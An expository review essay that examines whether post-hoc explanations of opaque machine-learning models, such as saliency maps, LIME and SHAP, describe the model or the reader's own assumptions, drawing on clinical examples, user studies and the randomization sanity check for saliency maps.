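# Do post-hoc explanations of opaque models reflect the model or the interpreter's own assumptions?

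## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make it true to the model?

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a chest scan or a loan application, and computes an output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the rules of that computation by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of past examples. The resulting model often works well, but its computation is very hard to understand. Explainable AI is the field that builds tools to give people an account of why a model produced a particular output. The dispute over these tools is whether the account a person ends up with describes the model or mostly reflects that person's own assumptions.

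An opaque model is one whose computation is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the more common term "black box" and includes secret commercial models. Secrecy is a different problem because publishing a model would solve it, whereas publishing the weights of a deep neural network would do little to make its computation easier to follow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test for a transparent model, the opposite of an opaque one. A person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Size matters more for this test than the type of model, so a linear model with enough features fails it, as does a deep enough decision tree.

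The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For example, Rudin describes a model that uses three if-then rules about age and number of past crimes to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Anyone can read the rules to see why the model flagged someone. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in the US justice system that needs more than 130 inputs.

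A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced afterwards by a separate procedure. People use one when the model is too large to understand directly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns how it behaved. A post-hoc explanation has to leave things out because, as Rudin argues, an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), by contrast, hold in *What is Interpretability?* that a neural network's output is already explainable by the standards philosophers apply to any other phenomenon, and that complexity only prevents us from understanding the explanation. Interpretation then means turning that explanation into another that people can grasp. Even on this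 view, someone interpreting a large network has to choose what to leave out.

### Four forms of explanation

A **saliency map**, or heat map, is a picture that marks the parts of an input that a method scores as important to the output. For a photograph that a network labels "dog", it might mark the pixels around the animal's head. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where every pixel has a weight and the size of the weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

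$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ is the gradient, which measures how fast that score changes as each pixel changes. The map plots the size of $w$ at each pixel. It describes the model's behavior only near that image, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may give a very different map.

A **feature attribution** is a number for each input feature that states its share in one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular method called LIME. In their example a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. To get the numbers, LIME makes many altered copies of the input with some features removed, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear model to the results. Copies closest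 to the original count most. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly $g$ matches the real model $f$ in the neighbourhood of the input $x$, and the second measures how complicated $g$ is. The method therefore gives up some accuracy for brevity by design.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory for splitting a payout among players. The players are the features, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how far the expected prediction moves at each step, and averages these changes over every possible order. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that LIME and SHAP compare a prediction with different averages. If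 a model estimates the chance that a certain driver will crash, the SHAP values add up to the difference from the average over all licensed drivers, while the LIME values add up to the difference from the average over drivers similar to this one, so the two lists can disagree and both be right.

A **counterfactual explanation** gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. The explanation describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model, such as income, but not the model's internal logic. Several such explanations can be true of the same applicant.

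**Generated text** is a written justification in ordinary language. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model uses the first one's internal state to describe its strategy in words. The second model was trained on human players' explanations, so its training rewarded sounding like a human player. Language models now write most such text, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026).

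### One attribution, worked through

Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.5 points for every year an applicant has spent in the current job, plus terms for other features. This applicant has been there 2 years, and the average is 6. For a linear model with independent features, Aas and colleagues show that the SHAP value reduces to the weight times the distance from the average:

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - E[x_j]) = 0.5 \times (2 - 6) = -2$$

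As the number shows, this applicant's time in the job makes the score exactly 2 points lower than it would have been with an average time in the job.

A reader who sees only "years in job: 2, attribution: −2" cannot tell, though, whether more years in a job raise or lower the score. If the average were 1 year and the weight were −2, the same applicant would also get −2 × (2 − 1) = −2, and in that model every further year would lower the score. An attribution of zero also doesn't mean that the model doesn't use a feature, since someone with exactly 6 years gets zero from the same weight of 0.5. Whether 6 years would have secured the loan depends on the cut-off and on the rest of the score. The attribution also depends on the choice of comparison group. Against recent graduates who average 2 years in their jobs, the same model gives the applicant an attribution of zero. *Feature Importance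 versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) uses "importance" for the weight and "influence" for the SHAP value, which would prevent some of this confusion if everyone did it.

Correlated features make things worse. The common way of computing SHAP values assumes that features are independent, and Aas and colleagues warn that the results can be very wrong when they are not, even for a linear model. Suppose a second feature, years at the current address, always equals years in the job, and the model gives it a weight of zero. SHAP values are defined by how the expected prediction changes once a feature's value is known, and here knowing either value reveals the other. The two features therefore get −1 each, although the model does not use the address. Assuming independence instead gives −2 for years in the job and 0 for years at the address. Aas and colleagues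 count the first pair as the true Shapley values, but someone who wants to know what the model computes might reasonably prefer the second. Readers cannot tell from the numbers alone which method the analyst used.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Researchers had often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other.

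To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they imagine a tool that draws heat maps over text. The tool highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, because sensible-looking maps would accompany correct answers. But the highlights would be unrelated to the model's computation, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness.

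Ribeiro and colleagues found the opposite case in their own tests. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on posts kept back from training. LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class, so training would be expected to produce a classifier that relies on it. The explanation looked silly because the model was relying on header text, and a reviewer who rejected it for that reason would have missed the flaw in the model.

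An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs without being faithful to it. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a second model that does use race could reproduce most of the predictions while misrepresenting how the first model computes them. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw in the analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

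Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems faithful doesn't help, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. Tests have to change something and observe the effect. In one test, researchers erase the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. In another, the randomization check, they replace the model's learned weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, so they want to measure how faithful each method is for particular tasks and kinds of input. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove Rudin's worry about explanations that are right 90 percent of the time, because readers still don't know whether a particular explanation is among the 10 percent that are wrong.

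### Predicting the model

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's outputs after seeing explanations. (Lipton applied the word to models that a person can work through by hand, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses it that way.) In a typical test, people study examples with explanations, then guess the model's outputs on new inputs. The test is attractive because it doesn't require ratings.

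People may guess a model's answers well without using the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested language models in place of people, on items chosen so that the model under study was right on half and wrong on half. Always giving the correct answer would therefore score 0.5. Language models that saw only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the model's errors. Adding explanations made little difference. Poché and colleagues think this is probably because the language models were mostly solving the task themselves, though they do not claim to have shown that the explanations went unused. Either way, a simulatability score means little without a matching score from participants who saw no explanation.

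### Two links where error can enter

A procedure produces an explanation of a model's output, and a reader uses it to draw a conclusion about the model. At the first step, the explanation can misstate the model, as in Rudin's race example. At the second, the reader can add something that the explanation didn't contain. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, similarly distinguish evidence from interpretation. On their account, gradients or weights have no inherent meaning, and any meaning someone proposes for them is a hypothesis that may be wrong.

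The second link can fail even when the first is sound. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems with two components: a selector that picks out some words from a text, and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. Suppose an invented film review mentions Iran and says the reviewer was disappointed by how short the film was. Suppose also that "Iran" correlates with negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector computes a negative label from "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted wrongly concludes that the system gave too much weight to one harsh word, even though the highlight accurately shows what the predictor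 used.

To test whether highlights in real systems could carry hidden signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the systems' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On a news dataset where chance is 25 percent, it scored between 35 and 42 percent, depending on the system. The highlights therefore carry information about the decision that someone reading the words would never notice, though this does not prove that the predictor uses the positions.

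With images, explanations leave the reader even more to fill in. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation tools but concedes that when a map marks the area of a kidney, a clinician cannot know whether the model used the kidney's shape or something else in the same place. Rudin shows two maps of the same dog photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Cinà and colleagues think that named features such as body mass index fare better because their meaning is clear. They do help, since the reader at least knows which quantity the number is about, but years in the job was also a named feature, and the reader still had to fill in what its −2 meant.

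Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) that people understand behaviour through a causal story, and that when an explanation omits part of that story, readers may fill it in wrongly. The *interpretability gap* is what a person must add to an explanation to conclude why the model decided as it did.

People can misread simple models too. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) notes that people tend to wrongly take the feature at the top of a decision tree for the most important one. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), even a linear model can be read properly only by someone who knows what the coefficients mean, whether the features share a scale and how correlation affects them. Rudin's remedy of using interpretable models therefore removes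 the gap between the model and its explanation, but people still have to interpret what they see. However, someone who has misread three rules about age and past crimes can go back and run them on another case, which a heat map does not allow.

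## Why might reviewers read their own intuitions into an explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians should not use post-hoc explanations to justify relying on a single prediction. Their example is a heat map of a chest X-ray, where red marks the areas that contributed most to the model's output and blue the areas that contributed least. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains that the map does not show which features of the red areas the model used. Clinicians have to fill that in, and they will probably assume that the model used whatever they find important there.

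Suppose the red patch covers the lower part of the left lung, where the image shows a cloudy area typical of pneumonia, the edge of the heart, some blood vessels and a faint texture from the scanner. A model could get the answer "pneumonia" from any of these, and the patch would be red in every case. A radiologist will notice the cloudy area, because radiologists learn to look for it, and may then assume the model found it too.

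### The argument, step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The map shows where the model found something useful, but not what it found there.
2. Anyone who wants to say why the model gave its answer therefore has to supply the "what".
3. People supply the feature that they would have used themselves.
4. So when a map looks right to an expert, this is only weak evidence that the model works as the expert does.

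The claim about "where" and "what" concerns software, so researchers can check it without studying readers. The number a saliency map assigns to a pixel does not show whether the model used a shape, an edge or a texture there. A clean demonstration would have two models produce matching maps while using different features in the same place. Rudin's matching maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are close to this, but they come from one network and two labels. Rudin grants that a map can help readers see which parts of an image the classifier leaves out.

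Even the location a heat map highlights may be unreliable. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a study of chest X-rays in which heat maps consistently located disease less well than radiologists did. This is a problem for anyone who uses the maps to find lesions, but it is ambiguous evidence of faithfulness, because comparing maps with radiologists' judgments measures how plausible the maps are. A map that misses the lesion could be a bad map, or an accurate map of a model that used the wrong part of the image.

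The second premise is a little too strong, because a careful reader could conclude only that "something in this area mattered". But that conclusion is of little use to a clinician who has to accept or reject a diagnosis, so there is pressure to infer more. We can find out how often people do so by asking them what they concluded.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is about psychology. Holm calls it well documented that people tend to confirm their own perceptions, but the two technical papers cited there study saliency methods, not the people who read them. Medical reviews have since repeated the claim. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2023) attributes the tendency to confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to information that agrees with what they already believe. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns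 of an "illusion of interpretability" when maps match clinical intuition. These reviews only restate the premise, which needs experimental evidence.

To test for this, researchers also have to know what the model uses, pick cases where this differs from what the reader would use, and then ask the reader what the model used. If a radiologist says that the model used the cloudy area, and it did, the answer doesn't show whether the radiologist was reading the map or guessing. Assuming that a model sees and decides as you would is called belief projection, and psychologists have since developed a formal model of it that makes testable predictions.

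### How weak is the evidence?

The conclusion can be put into numbers. Let $U$ mean that the model uses the cloudy area, and let $R$ mean that the map looks right to the radiologist. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(U \mid R)}{P(\text{not } U \mid R)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(R \mid U)}{P(R \mid \text{not } U)}$$

In an invented example, the radiologist starts out 50 percent confident that the model uses the cloudy area. The map looks right 90 percent of the time if the model does use that area, and 75 percent of the time if it uses something else that tends to sit in the same part of the lung. The last fraction is then 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, so a map that looks right should move the radiologist only from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

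Now suppose the rival explanation is that the model used a text label in the corner of the image. Such a model would produce a map that looks right perhaps 10 percent of the time. The fraction becomes 9, and the radiologist's confidence should rise from 50 to 90 percent. So the argument shows only that heat maps are weak evidence for ruling out features in the same part of the image as the one the expert has in mind.

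Models do sometimes rely on features outside the area a reviewer would expect. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote accepts that heat maps can expose glaring cases like these. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (2023) similarly judges that saliency maps are better at revealing that a model has focused on the wrong thing than at explaining a prediction. One of its examples is the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients. If the map is faithful, a red patch on that marker shows that the model is using the wrong thing, whereas a red patch on the lung doesn't show which feature of the lung the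 model is using.

The clinician's beliefs affect the reading again when the red patch falls on an unexpected part of the body. As Grote points out, the clinician may be unable to tell whether the model has picked up an artefact or a real pattern that people have missed. The map is the same in both cases, so the clinician will probably decide based on their opinion of the model.

Dermatologists diagnose melanoma partly by features at the border of a mole, and many saliency methods tend to pick out edges in any image. A map that only finds edges can therefore seem to show a model using the same features as a dermatologist. However, *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (2023) reports that most of the methods it tested failed to mark the borders, with the exception of Grad-CAM. The paper also acknowledges that its experiment could not measure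 whether the methods were picking up the same features as the experts, which is a serious limitation for a study of agreement.

### Earlier warnings and "ersatz understanding"

Lipton warned in 2016 that developers could produce "misleading but plausible explanations". If they keep adjusting an explanation method until its users are satisfied, they may optimise for plausibility without intending to deceive. Lipton compares this with university admissions, where crediting decisions to virtues such as "leadership" has disguised racial or gender discrimination. Readers' bias and developers' adjustments make each other worse. If readers prefer maps that match their beliefs, and developers keep the methods that readers prefer, the surviving methods will be those that produce such maps.

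According to Rudin, papers usually show the saliency map only for the correct label, which hides the problem. Readers see the dog's face highlighted for "Siberian husky" and find it convincing, but they never see the matching map for "transverse flute". Since saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, the maps could look the same even if the model were always wrong. Rudin also wants people to call approximations of an opaque model "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". Those terms would be more accurate for a list of weighted features, but they probably wouldn't change how people read saliency maps, because a radiologist would see the same red patch over the same cloudy area under any name.

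In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) call what readers gain from post-hoc explanations "ersatz understanding". A post-hoc method only approximates the opaque model, so the reasons it gives may have no causal connection with the prediction. People who read those reasons believe they understand the model better, when they may only understand the approximation.

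Ersatz understanding is a different problem from the interpretability gap in the chest X-ray example. It arises because a separate procedure produces the explanation, and a perfectly faithful procedure would eliminate it. The interpretability gap would remain, because a heat map could show exactly which pixels mattered and still leave the radiologist guessing about the cloudy area.

Babic and colleagues also think that people weave explanations into misleading stories, a tendency known as the narrative fallacy, and that simple explanations make them overconfident. Their evidence is the long history of medical reversals, in which doctors adopted a practice and later discovered that it did not work or did more harm than good. These reversals show that doctors can believe a convincing but false story about the body. Extending this to stories about software is a reasonable analogy, but it doesn't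 establish how often people believe false ones.

They also make an exception for researchers who use many approximations of a model to generate hypotheses and then test them. This exception suggests that the harm comes from wrong guesses that go uncorrected. A researcher who guesses wrongly about the model will find out from the test, but a clinician with a waiting patient usually won't.

Holm disputes the charge that post-hoc explanations must misrepresent the model. Scientists accept idealised models such as the ideal gas law as real explanations, although no gas obeys the law exactly, so a simplified account of a neural network could be a real explanation too. This seems right in principle, but physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance at very high pressure, and can avoid using it there. Nobody has a comparable rule for when to distrust a heat map. Holm more or less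 concedes this by saying that the challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models.

### What an explanation would need to contain

Jacovi and colleagues identify the gaps in an explanation that readers might fill with their own beliefs. They draw on research into what psychologists call folk concepts, the ideas that people use to explain one another's behaviour. In their running example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car drives at 50. It then hits a bump that its sensors could not detect, veers off the road and crashes into a wall.

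They divide a complete account into four parts. The *representation causes* are things in the world that affected what the software registered, here the sign and the debris. The *internal representation* is what the software registered, here a limit of 50. The *external causes*, such as the bump, contributed to the crash without affecting what the software registered. The *contrast case* is what would have happened otherwise. Here, the car would have read the sign correctly if its camera had been clean.

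A heat map or feature attribution shows which part of the input affected the model's output, but not what the model detected there. In Jacovi and colleagues' example, a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may suppose that the model detected a country, and compare "Mexican" with "Indian". Another may suppose that it detected a type of food, and compare it with "fish". Both readings fit the highlight, but they lead to different predictions about the next review. Similarly, the radiologist looking at the chest X-ray knows which region mattered but has to guess what the model detected in it.

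Other methods leave out other parts of the explanation. Some tools detect human-recognisable concepts inside a network, and might indicate that the model represented "whiskers" when it classified a cat as a carnivore, but not what caused that representation. Readers will assume that the cat's whiskers were responsible, although the model may have mistaken blades of grass in the background for whiskers. Other tools show the training image that most influenced a decision, such as a picture of a tiger. If the model has called a cat a carnivore, readers will look for something the cat and the tiger share, such as stripes or membership of the cat family. If it has wrongly called a lion a non-carnivore, readers may treat the same tiger as a contrast and look for what the lion lacks.

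Holm suggests adding text to heat maps to state which features were significant in the model's decision. The framework partly supports this, because the map would supply the cause and the text the representation. If both were faithful, the radiologist would no longer have to guess about the cloudy area. But a system that learned to write such text from radiologists' explanations would tend to mention what radiologists mention, so it could repeat the radiologist's guess with more authority. Jacovi and colleagues also note that explanations in ordinary language may strengthen people's tendency to attribute human thinking to software.

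They use this tendency to explain why the guesses resemble the guesser. People understand an actor by imagining what they would have done in its position, even when the actor isn't human. In a 1944 experiment, people attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes, and in a 2021 study, both computer-science students and non-experts read human-like thinking into AI systems. These findings make it more believable that a radiologist would project, but they don't show that the radiologist would choose the cloudy area in particular, which the third premise requires. The gaps in the framework are also places where readers could go wrong, but Jacovi and colleagues work them out for an imagined reader and don't measure how often real readers make these mistakes.

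Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful when it leaves the reader with a coherent picture of the model, one that further observations do not contradict. Faithfulness helps with this but isn't required, and a wrong picture can stay coherent for a long time. If the cloudy area and the scanner texture occur together in every scan that a radiologist sees, nothing will contradict the belief that the model uses the cloudy area until the hospital replaces the scanner. For this reason, Jacovi and colleagues want explanations to be interactive, so that readers can change the input and look for contradictions themselves. This would help readers who go looking, but someone who is already satisfied with the explanation has little reason to.

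### Do named features close the gap?

Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mostly to images, because the features in health records have a clear meaning from the start. They argue that if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level and body mass index, that may be enough for a clinician to judge whether the output is sensible.

Lipton's paper gives the example of a model for predicting death from pneumonia, which learned that patients who also had asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have treated them less. A doctor who sees "asthma, lowers risk" in a list of features will realise that something is wrong, but a heat map probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

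But the example also shows that readers still have to work out what a named feature stands for. If the list gives only the size of each feature's influence and not its direction, "asthma" near the top looks sensible, since a doctor would expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. Even if the list gives the direction, the doctor has to work out from knowledge of hospitals that asthma stands for better treatment. Lipton gives another case, in which the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Clinicians have less to fill in here than with the chest X-ray and are better equipped to do it, so Cinà and colleagues are right that images are the worst case.

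Cinà and colleagues accept that people more readily believe explanations that confirm their views, and they recommend training. They point out that many researchers misunderstand p-values, but nobody considers this a good reason to give up significance testing. Europe already regulates the training of people who use medical devices. They add that clinicians would weigh an explanation against other evidence, as they already do when a scan and a blood test disagree.

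The comparison with p-values is less reassuring than Cinà and colleagues intend, because the misuse they describe has persisted even though researchers are trained in statistics. A p-value also has a correct definition, so an instructor can mark a student's reading of it as right or wrong. With the red patch on the lung, neither the instructor nor the student knows what the model used, so training could at most teach students to stop at "something in this area mattered". That would be worth teaching, but it would make the map much less useful to a clinician who wants to know whether to believe the diagnosis.

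### Testing the model instead

Ghassemi and colleagues would rather validate models than explain their individual outputs. As Holm quotes them, they want "thorough and rigorous validation" across many populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately affected. Doctors already rely on this kind of evidence when they prescribe some drugs that randomised trials have shown to work but whose mechanism remains unknown after decades of research.

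Testing a model in a trial avoids the interpretability gap, since no one has to say why the model gave its answers. Babic and colleagues want something similar, and stress that regulators should examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it. That would capture the effects of any misreading, whatever its cause. Such testing was far from normal practice when they wrote in 2021. Most AI devices had reached the US market through a procedure that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial.

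According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can be useful in general but not for an individual case, where users too often have to rely on an unjustified intuition about whether the explanation makes sense. The distinction is reasonable because, in one X-ray, the cloudy area and the scanner texture may both lie under the red patch. Over a thousand X-rays from several hospitals, one will sometimes appear without the other, and an analyst can check which one the red patches follow. Grote agrees that grouping heat maps over many cases could help somewhat to understand the model as a whole, but thinks the maps are too coarse to do much more.

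Grote's main objection to relying on validation is that trial results transfer less well for AI models than for drugs. A drug that works in one hospital will generally work in another, whereas a model can fail in a different hospital in the same city because the cameras, patients or ways of labelling data are different. In training, one model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than expert ophthalmologists, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. Good average performance may also be weak evidence that a model is right about a particular patient. These are sound reasons to keep testing a model after it is in use, but less clearly reasons to want heat maps, because the hospital in Thailand could tell that the images were too dark without using one.

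Holm's objection is about what doctors owe patients. A well-validated but opaque model might rank the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommend removing both breasts. If she asks why this is better than the alternatives, her doctor can only answer that the model is usually right. Holm rightly argues that this falls short of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the reasons together. But the doctor's need for a reason does not make a post-hoc explanation a good source of one. If the doctor fills gaps in the explanation with his or her own beliefs, the patient will hear the doctor's reasons presented as the model's, which seems worse than admitting that nobody knows why the model made its recommendation. Holm claims only that current methods could in principle solve this problem, not that they do.

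Cinà and colleagues consider the choice between validation and explanation a false one, because thorough evaluation should happen anyway. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and that explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. This is a sensible use of the tools, close to the exception that Babic and colleagues make for researchers. The risk is that this screening will catch models that rely on text labels but miss those that rely on scanner texture in the right part of the lung, whose explanations look plausible.

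### Transparent models

Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin argues that, for structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between the two, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. In a project on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent, and interpretable results helped the team correct problems in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and others, adds that reasonable-seeming explanations can do harm by discouraging people from looking for an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

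If a hospital uses predictions of kidney damage to ration dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues would choose a transparent model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to know the rules. For detecting irregular heartbeats, they would choose the most accurate model. Transparent models are harder to build for images, because the features themselves have to be learned. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible in clinical medicine and puts more hope in neural networks with some interpretable components, such as a system for reading mammograms modeled on radiologists' practice of reasoning from earlier cases. But as the tiger example suggests, the reader has to guess in what respect two images are alike unless the system also specifies it.

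Researchers are now trying to extend the idea to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the trouble with post-hoc methods to how developers train models. Standard training rewards only accurate prediction, so it doesn't produce a set of readable variables that the prediction depends on. Post-hoc methods may still find some, but they aren't guaranteed to.

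All of this assumes people will read a transparent model correctly. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, contrasts post-hoc rationales, which persuade, with intrinsic interpretability, which reflects how the model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test how people use a transparent model.

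Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw a black box. The model used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, for some participants and eight for others. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

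The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, to test whether people would notice a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients could have noticed this, but they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw a black box.

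A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients were distracting people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who did not get the message, those who saw the coefficients again did worse at correcting the model, but there was no significant difference among those who got it.

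Grote cites these results as a sign that people struggle to detect faults even in quite simple models. They do show that, but they support Rudin more than this suggests. People with the coefficients overlooked how strange the apartment was, but they were not wrong about the model, and in the two-feature version they predicted its outputs better than any other group. People with the black box guessed too low when asked what it would predict for the strange apartment, apparently because they assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account as they did. This is belief projection, and it happened without any explanation to project onto. Their low guesses may even have helped them by pulling their final estimates closer to a sensible price.

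So a transparent model can correct people's beliefs about it and still make their decisions worse. It also has to be short to correct those beliefs. Participants who saw all eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model than any other group, including those who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments that could show it, and real models often have more than eight coefficients.

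The participants were members of the public working with one linear model of one city's housing market, and doctors or auditors might do better. None of them received a heat map or a list of SHAP values, so the experiments cannot show whether a transparent model is better or worse than an opaque one with an explanation attached. Transparency most clearly helped the researchers, who designed the trap by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been more difficult with a black box.

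## How much does an explanation depend on what the model learned?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomization check, which replaces a model's weights with random numbers. If an explanation stays the same afterward, it can't have described anything the model learned. Researchers still use the check and argue about it.

### The randomization check

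The check works like this for an image classifier:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image, using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image with the same method.
4. Compare the two maps, then randomize the next layer down, and carry on until no learned weights remain.

The final network has the same architecture (arrangement of layers and connections) as the original, but its answers are no better than guesses. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

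| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the responses of a late layer, weighted by their effect on the class score | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Signs scramble, object stays visible |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one | Signs scramble, object stays visible |
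| Guided BackProp | Computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Guided BackProp and Grad-CAM maps | Almost no change |

To illustrate the middle two rows, suppose an image has two black background pixels with a value of 0, and two pixels from a white digit with values of 0.9 and 0.8. A linear model has learned the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 for these pixels, so gradient × input gives 0, 0, 2.7 and −1.6. If we replace the weights with the random numbers −1, 2, −2 and 1, the map becomes 0, 0, −1.8 and 0.8. The digit stands out from the background in both maps, because the background pixels are 0 and multiplying them by any weight gives 0. A picture that shows only the size of each number would therefore look much the same for both models. The change is visible in the signs, since the pixel that counted most towards the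 answer now counts against it.

Guided BackProp fails more completely. Its maps tend to show the outlines of objects, and Adebayo and colleagues found that they look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model. To see where the outlines might come from, the researchers analysed a network with a single layer that slides one small filter across the image. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby filter positions activate. In a uniform area, all the positions behave alike, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of activation differs, which produces a line on the map. This happens whatever the filter's weights are, and the researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

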